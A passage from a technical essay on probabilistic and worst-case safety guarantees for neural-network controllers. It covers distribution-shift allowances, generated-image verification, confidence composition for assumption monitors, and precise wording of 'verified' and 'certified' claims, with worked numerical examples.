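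To allow for a real system that behaves differently from the simulator, they limit the distance between the two distributions of runs. Their experiments use total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If this distance is at most τ = 0.15, a margin that holds for 95% of simulated runs holds for at least 80% of real ones. To guarantee a success rate of 1−ε on the real system, they therefore calibrate at slightly more than 1−ε+τ. If τ is as large as ε, no finite margin works, so a 99% guarantee requires τ below 0.01.

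This allowance works even where the density ratio described earlier is infinite. Suppose a simulator is exact in dry weather and doesn't model rain, and one real run in ten takes place in rain. The total variation distance is then at most 0.1, whatever the system does in the rain.

The enlarged set thus rests on three kinds of support:

| What the claim is about | Claim for the quadcopter example | Support |
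|---|---|---|
| The surrogate | Every permitted start leads to a prediction inside the set | Proof |
| The simulator | A new run stays within the margin of its prediction with probability at least 95% | 10,000 calibration runs |
| The real system | A new run stays within the margin of its prediction with probability at least 80% | The same runs, and the assumption that τ is at most 0.15 |

In the experiments, the "real" systems were simulations with more noise. For a quadcopter with 12 state variables, Hashemi and colleagues multiplied the noise variance by 1.8, which gave an estimated shift of 0.14. The margin with the allowance was guaranteed to cover 80% of the shifted runs and covered 88.6%, while a margin calibrated at 80% without the allowance covered 70.9%. On an unstable oscillator with two state variables, the allowance raised coverage from 55.7% to 95.9%. The guarantee there was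 77%. The enlarged quadcopter set contained all 10,000 shifted test runs with or without the allowance, because the set for the surrogate was already wide.

One quadcopter experiment aims at 99.99% without any shift, using 20,000 calibration runs. An earlier version of the method bounded each of the 1,200 numbers in a trajectory separately and would have needed at least 24 million runs. The 99.99% is marginal, as the paper says. With 20,000 runs, the conformal margin is the second-largest score, and its coverage falls below 99.99% with probability 41%.

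The user supplies τ. The paper remarks that engineers can estimate it from data, and its experiments use 300,000 runs to do so. A team that can run the real system many times can calibrate on those runs directly, and 99 are enough for a 99% marginal claim. An estimate is also not an upper bound on the true distance. If the real system rounds positions to the millimetre and the simulator does not, the two distributions share almost no values, so their total variation distance is close to 1. An estimate that groups values into bins would still be near zero. A sound value of τ needs an argument about how the two systems differ, as in the rain example.

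### Proofs about generated images

Unlike the methods described so far, *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes a model of the camera in the proof. The model is an image generator g(s, z), a network trained to produce an image from a state s and a vector z of ten random numbers. The vector stands for everything else that affects the image, such as light and road texture. The verifier then bounds the controller's command over every z at once.

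Their guarantee combines a worst-case claim about z with a statistical claim about starts. For each of N random starts, the verifier checks that the system stays safe for K steps for every z, even if z changes at each step. If it succeeds for |V| of the N starts, then with confidence 1−δ the share of starts that are safe for every z is at least |V|/N minus a sampling allowance.

The allowance is the same as in the paper by Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, three percentage points for N = 2,000 and δ = 5%, but here δ is placed correctly and there are no further factors. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, this allowance holds for all horizons K at once, so readers can look at the curve of safe shares before choosing K.

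The result covers only images that the generator can produce. Ma and colleagues extend it to the camera by assuming that, for every state and every environment, some z gives an image within a distance ϵ of what the camera would see. Under this assumption, they prove that the set computed for all images within ϵ of a generated one contains every state the real system can reach. The proof is correct, so the guarantee for the real system depends on whether the assumption holds.

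They test the assumption on separate camera images. For each one, an optimiser searches for the z whose generated image is closest, and the paper reports the average squared error per pixel, which falls quickly as z gets more components. The search can miss the best z, so the true distances may be smaller than reported. But the assumption concerns the worst image in any environment, and an average can hide a few bad images or a few bad pixels within an image. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, an error of 0.001 in a 64 × 64 image can mean that four pixels are completely wrong and the rest are perfect, and a distant pole may cover only four pixels.

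The conference paper gives no value for ϵ, so readers can't tell how far the verified images extend beyond the generator's own. If ϵ is smaller than the true distance for some images, the computed set may miss states that the real system reaches. A generator trained only on dry roads may have no z that produces an image of a wet road. The verifier would then approve a controller for every z even though the controller fails on wet roads.

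Recorded runs could support a weaker claim about the camera. Engineers would run the controller 459 times in the real environment, find the closest generated image for each camera image, and record the largest distance in each run. The search must stay inside the range of z that the verifier covers. Taking the largest of the 459 distances as ϵ gives 99% confidence that at least 99% of new runs stay within ϵ. If the verifier, using this ϵ, then proves 90% of 2,000 fresh starts safe, we have 94% confidence that at least 86% of runs are safe. The 86% is 90% minus three points for sampling error in the 2,000 starts and one point for runs that may exceed ϵ. The claim covers only a random run in an environment like those of the recorded runs.

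The researchers tested the method on a taxiing aircraft, lane following in a driving simulator, lane following with a tenth-scale car in a physical miniature city, and a simulated drone. The first three tests used grayscale images of 8 × 16 pixels. For the miniature city, the researchers adapted the driving simulator's image generator with 400 hand-labelled photographs. Their training method produced higher safety bounds than three competing methods, but this comparison used generated images. For the physical car, the bounds also assume that the generator, after being adapted with those photographs, can produce everything the camera might see in the city, and that the equations of motion are accurate.

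### Confidence that changes during a run

Engineers can also check a premise while the system is running. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) start from a proof with explicit assumptions and write the condition for safety as a logical formula over them. For a system that needs both a good starting state and an accurate dynamics model, the formula is "A₁ and A₂". With two redundant sensors, it may be "A₁ or A₂". A monitor for each assumption estimates the probability that it holds from recent observations, and a composition function combines these estimates into one for the whole formula.

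Such a number differs from a confidence level, even when both are 90%. A confidence level is a property of the calibration procedure, so it is fixed before the system runs and is the same in sun and fog. A monitor's report changes from moment to moment. If the monitor is calibrated, the assumption holds in 90% of the moments at which it reports 90%. This probability is taken over moments across runs, rather than over the calibration data the engineers could have drawn.

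Engineers establish calibration from finite data, so a calibration claim needs its own confidence level. Suppose 100 independent runs each contain one moment at which the monitor reports about 90%, and 90 of those runs end safely. Then with 95% confidence, at least 83% of such moments are safe. A monitor that always reports the overall average is calibrated but useless, because its reports don't distinguish dangerous moments from harmless ones. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore also measure how well the reports separate the two.

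They compare several composition functions. The product multiplies the monitors' reports as if the assumptions were independent, and the squared product is more cautious. The weighted average gives more weight to monitors whose reports vary less. Logistic regression and a Bayesian method learn the combination from joint data on all the monitors and assumptions.

For the proof, overestimates matter more than underestimates. If the assumptions imply safety, a combined report that never overstates the chance that the formula holds also never overstates the chance that the system is safe, and the paper proves this with a matching bound on the error. Predicting failures also requires that the system usually fail when the assumptions do, which no proof of safety establishes. In the experiments, 18% of the mountain car runs that violated the formula still ended safely, as did 6% of those for an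 underwater vehicle.

The mountain car had to climb a hill that was sometimes steeper than the verified model allowed. The underwater vehicle followed a pipeline, with a 33% chance that a fin got stuck. The data contained 2,002 runs of the mountain car and 194 of the underwater vehicle. In the table, the average error is the mean gap between the reported probability of safety and the observed frequency, in percentage points. Overconfidence is the largest amount by which the reported probability exceeded the observed frequency in any of ten ranges. Separation is the probability that a safe moment gets a higher reported probability than an unsafe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

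| Method | Car: average error | Car: overconfidence | Car: separation | Vehicle: average error | Vehicle: overconfidence | Vehicle: separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 28.5 | 45.6 | 0.70 | 11.1 | 31.6 | 0.80 |
| Second monitor alone | 24.1 | 43.6 | 0.67 | 23.9 | 31.7 | 0.66 |
| Product | 12.9 | 18.0 | 0.78 | 10.7 | 18.4 | 0.82 |
| Squared product | 21.3 | 17.5 | 0.78 | 23.9 | −4.4 | 0.82 |
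| Weighted average | 22.3 | 46.7 | 0.74 | 18.8 | 41.7 | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression | 12.9 | −1.8 | 0.76 | 7.9 | 14.3 | 0.83 |
| Bayesian method | 32.8 | 57.2 | 0.76 | 14.0 | 22.0 | 0.92 |

The product separates safe from unsafe moments better than either monitor alone, but it still overstates safety by up to 18 points. Ruchkin and colleagues recalibrated the monitors to penalize overconfidence more heavily, which helped on the vehicle. On the car, the product and the squared product barely improved, because the second monitor became less cautious in its reports above 90%, which an operator would rely on most. The researchers suggest using such monitors for early warning and not to make the final judgment about safety.

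The theory allows even larger errors. If both monitors are perfectly calibrated and the product of their reported probabilities is x, the theorem guarantees only that both assumptions hold with probability x². A product of 90% guarantees 81%, and a product of 50% guarantees 25%. The proofs cover only two assumptions.

The car's 196,449 recorded moments and the vehicle's 3,880 are also far from independent, since many come from the same run. Engineers who split such data into halves for calibration and testing need to keep each run within one half. Otherwise each half contains near-copies of moments in the other, and the test makes the monitor look better than it is.

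### When the assumptions depend on each other

As with confidence levels, multiplying is exact only under independence, here of the assumptions given the monitors' reports. Suppose both monitors report the same probability, and that it is correct. The probability that both assumptions hold can then lie anywhere between the first and last columns:

| Each monitor reports | Failures never coincide | Independent (product) | Failures always coincide |
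|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 81% | 90% |
| 70% | 40% | 49% | 70% |
| 50% | 0% | 25% | 50% |

The first column is the union bound. The product is close to the worst case when the reported probabilities are high, but it can be 25 percentage points too high when they are moderate.

Ruchkin and colleagues write that assuming independence is "conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of violations". In the table, a shared cause makes the assumption of independence conservative, because failures then coincide and the product is too low. The remark is right for a formula with "or". If fog blinds a camera and a laser scanner on the same 10% of days, at least one of them works on 90% of days, but assuming independence would give 99%.

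A shared cause can also act through the monitors to make the product higher than the joint probability. Suppose the cart's proof requires a small camera error and little wheel slip, and it rains in 10% of runs. Rain always ruins the camera's estimate and makes the wheels slip in half of the rainy runs. In dry weather both assumptions hold.

The camera's monitor can't detect rain, so it always reports 90%. The slip monitor can, and it reports 50% in rain and 100% otherwise. Both are perfectly calibrated. In dry weather the product is 90%, although the true probability is 100%. In rain the product is 45%, although the true probability is zero. Averaged over all runs, the product is 85.5% and the true probability is 90%, so the product is conservative on average but too high in rain, the only dangerous weather.

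The theorems exclude this case by assuming that the combined report adds no information about an assumption beyond what that assumption's own monitor provides. Here, the slip monitor's low report means that it is raining, and so that the camera has failed, but the product cannot use this information. Logistic regression and the Bayesian method can learn this relationship from recorded runs, because the data include what happened to both assumptions when the slip monitor reported 50%. But with these methods, engineers can no longer develop and calibrate each monitor separately, and they need enough rainy runs in the data.

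## Writing the claim so that it says what was shown

A monitor's report of 90%, a confidence level of 90% and a 90% share of safe runs are different things, but a writer can shorten any of them to "verified" or "guaranteed" in an abstract. Researchers disagree about which results justify those words.

### Which results count as formal guarantees

Samari and colleagues allow a formal guarantee about unseen data to hold "in a worst-case or distributional sense", so the term covers both a scenario-approach result about most states and a grid proof about all states. Lindemann and colleagues also list probabilistic guarantees as one type of formal safety guarantee.

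The best argument for this usage is that a statistical guarantee is a theorem too. Conformal prediction has a proof that holds for the exact number of samples used and requires no knowledge of the controller's internals. Worst-case proofs also depend on assumptions, such as correct equations of motion and a valid limit on disturbances. And if the system itself is random, "every run is safe" may be false even for a very safe machine, in which case a probability of safety is the most anyone can prove.

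The broad usage still narrowly excludes ordinary testing. *Science of Safe AI* counts probabilistic guarantees from sampling as formal but says that testing and simulation provide no formal guarantees. The cart's 459 clean runs amount to a guarantee only if the team drew the starts independently from a stated distribution and fixed the number of runs in advance. Otherwise they are ordinary testing.

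Nath and colleagues take the strict view, contrasting "hard guarantees" with "weaker probabilistic guarantees". They point out that conformal prediction needs calibration runs and later runs to be exchangeable, which data from feedback-controlled systems often violate. Versions that adapt during operation avoid this requirement but guarantee only a long-run average. A worst-case guarantee covers every starting state and disturbance in its sets, so a change of conditions within those sets cannot break it. It is also easier to build on because it can be used as a fact in the next proof, whereas the workshop participants found probabilistic guarantees hard to integrate when reasoning about larger systems.

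For users, a worst-case claim differs from a claim about 99% of runs mainly in what a single crash proves. If all the premises hold, one crash refutes the worst-case claim but is compatible with the 99% claim. An accident investigator who reads only that a system was "verified" can't tell whether the proof was wrong, a premise failed, or the run was among the permitted 1%.

Calling a guarantee "statistical" doesn't ensure that it has a valid confidence level. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of guarantee: Boolean (a definite yes or a counterexample), approximate (a proved bound), "anytime" approximate (a pair of proved bounds that can be tightened until they meet) and statistical (a stated error tolerance). Its section on statistical guarantees includes estimating a Lipschitz constant by extreme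 value theory. In the barrier-certificate example, that kind of fit missed the narrow spike and gave no valid confidence level.

"Certified" has even more meanings. In the same survey, certification is a process in which a manufacturer demonstrates to an authority, such as the European Aviation Safety Agency, that a product behaves correctly. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines a certificate as a function whose properties, "if they hold", establish safety. In *Lumos* (2025), which deals with language models, certification means sampling prompts, counting acceptable answers and computing a confidence interval. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes statistical certification for AI regulation and notes that its main drawback is that the result depends on the quality and distribution of the samples. A reader who sees only "certified"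 may therefore think that an authority approved a system when a team has counted successes in a sample.

Even the word "sound" has more than one meaning. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) calls a statistical procedure sound if its lower bound on the probability of success is correct with at least the stated confidence. Unlike a sound reachability tool, such a procedure may sometimes give a wrong bound.

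*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) offers a workable compromise by treating formal verification as the special case of quantitative assurance that gives a 100% guarantee under specified assumptions. Writers who prefer to use "verified" more broadly can avoid most misunderstandings by stating the share, the distribution and the confidence in the same sentence.

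### The parts of a complete claim

Vin and colleagues' tool combines proofs, simulated tests and assumptions about components into one argument about a whole system. It outputs a tree that traces the final number back to each piece of evidence. One case study is a simulated drone that flies along a wall in wind. The table lists the parts of a complete claim and gives each one for the drone.

| Part | Entry for the drone |
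|---|---|
| Property and horizon | The drone keeps a minimum clearance from the wall and the floor, and approaches each of them when it is far enough away, until the simulated run ends |
| Initial states | The scenes that the scenario program can generate |
| "All", or a share under a distribution | At least 99.81% of runs, with scenes drawn as the program draws them |
| Confidence, and what is random | 99.9%, over the draw of the simulated tests |
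| Proved steps | The controllers and the filter that merges sensor readings meet their specifications |
| Premises assumed | Limits on sensor errors in light wind with good satellite reception, and on how far the drone's movement departs from its commands |
| Premises estimated | Behaviour in all other conditions, from simulation |
| Regions and looks at the data | One tested group of scenes, with the number of tests fixed in advance |

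A shortened claim can lose several of these parts at once. Vin and colleagues write that after four hours of testing their analysis "already certifies 99.64% correctness". The sentence before it gives the confidence, and a footnote elsewhere limits test results to the simulated system. Someone who quotes the phrase alone drops the confidence, the distribution and the simulator. The 99.64% figure is also one point on a curve of bounds against testing time. Each bound holds separately at 99.9% confidence, so a team that stops testing when the curve looks good can't claim the full 99.9% confidence for its result.

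The share of scenes that can be claimed safe depends on the mix of scenes. The proof covers the 53% of scenes in which all sensors work within their rated conditions, so the tests can concentrate on the other 47%. If the assumptions hold, all of the permitted failures, which make up 0.19% of scenes, could fall in that 47%, making the failure rate there 0.4%. The claim for a drone that flies only in these difficult conditions can therefore be only 99.6%.

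In this tool, each specification has the form "if the assumption holds, then the guarantee holds", and a run that violates the assumption counts as a success. A narrower assumption can raise the reported share of successes without making the machine any safer, so the claim should include how often the assumption held.

A confidence level can itself be an assumption. The tool's other case study, an automatic braking system for cars, ends with a probability of 94.59% at 99.8% confidence. The 99.8% is the product of two 99.9% levels, one of which comes from simulated tests. The other is for the claim that full braking slows the car as required in at least 99% of cases. Vin and colleagues assume this claim and its confidence level, reasoning that outside testing could establish them. Without the tree, a reader would think the whole 99.8% came from measurement.

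The symbols don't always make clear what is random. Lindemann and colleagues explain that they use "Prob" liberally, sometimes for randomness in the new case alone and sometimes for randomness in the calibration data as well. When they state a calibration-conditional guarantee, they avoid this ambiguity by attaching a phrase to each probability, "over the draw of calibration datapoints" and "over the draw of a test datapoint".

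### One claim built from numbers

Suppose engineers simulate a cart that steers by camera, with random wheel slip and random camera noise. They divide the starting range of 8 to 10 metres into 20 regions of 10 centimetres each. For each region, a sound tool computes the tube of the halving model over three seconds. The engineers want to enlarge each tube so that it contains at least 99% of the simulated cart's runs from that region, with 99.9% confidence that all 20 enlarged tubes do so.

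The total δ is 0.1%, so each of the 20 regions gets 0.005%. For each run, the engineers record one score, the largest gap between the cart and the model at any time in the run, and they use the largest score in the region as the bound. As in the camera-based study, 0.99^n must be at most the region's share of δ, which gives n = 986 runs per region, or 19,720 in total. If the engineers had set a separate bound for each of the three seconds, they would have needed about 3,300 runs per region, because the union bound would have split both ε and δ among the three bounds.

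Suppose the largest gap in the region from 9.0 to 9.1 metres is 61 centimetres. The model ends between 1.125 and 1.1375 metres from the wall, so the enlarged tube ends between 0.515 and 1.7475 metres, and the verdict is "safe". In the two regions nearest the wall, the largest gaps are 1.07 and 1.03 metres. Both exceed the model's remaining distance, so the verdict there is "unknown". The other 18 regions pass. The full claim is:

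> Calibration used 19,720 independent simulated runs, 986 in each of 20 regions fixed in advance. With 99.9% confidence over the draw of those runs, this controller keeps the simulated cart off the wall for three seconds with probability at least 99% in every one of the 18 regions declared safe, which cover starts from 8.2 to 10 metres. This probability assumes that the start is drawn uniformly from the region and that wheel slip and camera noise follow the simulator's distribution. The model's tube is proved for every start in each region, while the limit on the gap between cart and model is estimated from the calibration runs.

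An abstract has less room, but this version is still true:

> With 99.9% confidence, the simulated cart avoids the wall for three seconds in at least 99% of runs from random starts in each of 18 regions (8.2 to 10 m). Two other regions remain undecided.

It leaves out how the engineers reached the result, which the body of the paper can explain. It keeps everything that limits the result.

### Three tempting versions that are false

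The claim "With 99.9% confidence, the cart is safe from every start between 8.2 and 10 metres" implies that the chance of a false certificate is at most 0.1%. That chance can be 37%, because an oily band a tenth of a millimetre wide takes up 0.1% of its region, and all 986 calibration runs miss it with probability 37%.

The sentence "At least 99.9% of runs from each region are safe" presents the confidence level as a share of runs. The 986 runs per region support a 99.9% share with only 63% confidence for a single region, and with less than 0.01% confidence for all 20 regions at once. To make that claim at the original confidence, the engineers would need 9,899 runs per region.

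The claim "Wherever operators release the cart between 8.2 and 10 metres, it avoids the wall in at least 99% of runs" omits the condition that starts are uniform within each region, so it fails for the operator with the chalk mark. If all the starts come from one half of a region, the guaranteed share of safe runs falls to 98%. Operators can favour some regions over others, because the bound holds in each region.

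### Reporting only the regions that passed

The engineers may list the 18 successful regions without lowering their confidence. With 99.9% confidence, all 20 bounds are good at once, so any subset of them is good too, even one the engineers choose after seeing the results.

Separate guarantees don't have this property. Suppose the engineers calibrate each of the 20 regions at 95% confidence, which takes 299 runs per region, and suppose the cart crashes in slightly more than 1% of runs from every region. If a calibration run crashes, its gap is at least as large as the model's distance from the wall, so the result for that region is always "unknown". Each region has about a 5% chance of no crashes in its 299 runs. The chance that at least one of the 20 passes is therefore about 64%, the same as for the 20 bad controllers, and every guarantee in the published list is then false. On average,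 19 of the 20 calibrations give a good bound, as 95% confidence implies, but those calibrations end in "unknown" and the list leaves them out. With 986 runs per region, the chance that any region passes is at most 0.1%.

The simultaneous guarantee covers only the regions that the engineers counted when they divided δ. If they split the two undecided regions into four and calibrate each with 986 fresh runs, they make 24 statements in total, and the total δ rises to about 0.12%. The list must also not be presented as applying to every start between 8 and 10 metres. For a random start in that range, the results guarantee safety in only 89.1% of runs, because the two undecided regions contain a tenth of the starts.

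### Why high precision does not repair a wrong theorem

Authors sometimes defend a strong theorem with test results, for instance by reporting that nearly all the regions declared safe were safe in simulation. Suppose the calibration missed the tenth-of-a-millimetre band, and the engineers publish the "every start" version and then test 1,000 fresh random starts in each of the 18 regions. There is a 37% chance that no run crashes, which would give a measured precision of 100% even though the published claim is false.

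As with the pendulum, the tests support a stronger claim about a random run than the calibration does. If none of the 18,000 runs crashes, the engineers can say with 99.9% confidence that at most 0.04% of runs from random starts between 8.2 and 10 metres crash. That claim applies only to this cart, so anyone applying the method to another machine has only the theorem to rely on. In the camera-based study's toy example, the true probability was zero, although the theorem guaranteed 95%.

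A single precision figure also can't test a confidence level, because it comes from one calibration. Lindemann and colleagues describe the proper check: repeat the whole calibration many times, measure the coverage of each resulting bound on fresh runs, and examine the distribution of the results. For the cart, if the theorem is correct, the probability of a bad calibration is at most one in a thousand. Even a thousand repetitions, which would take 19.7 million calibration runs, would be too few to reliably distinguish a 0.1% failure rate from a 0.2% one, so the 99.9% confidence has to come from a correct proof.
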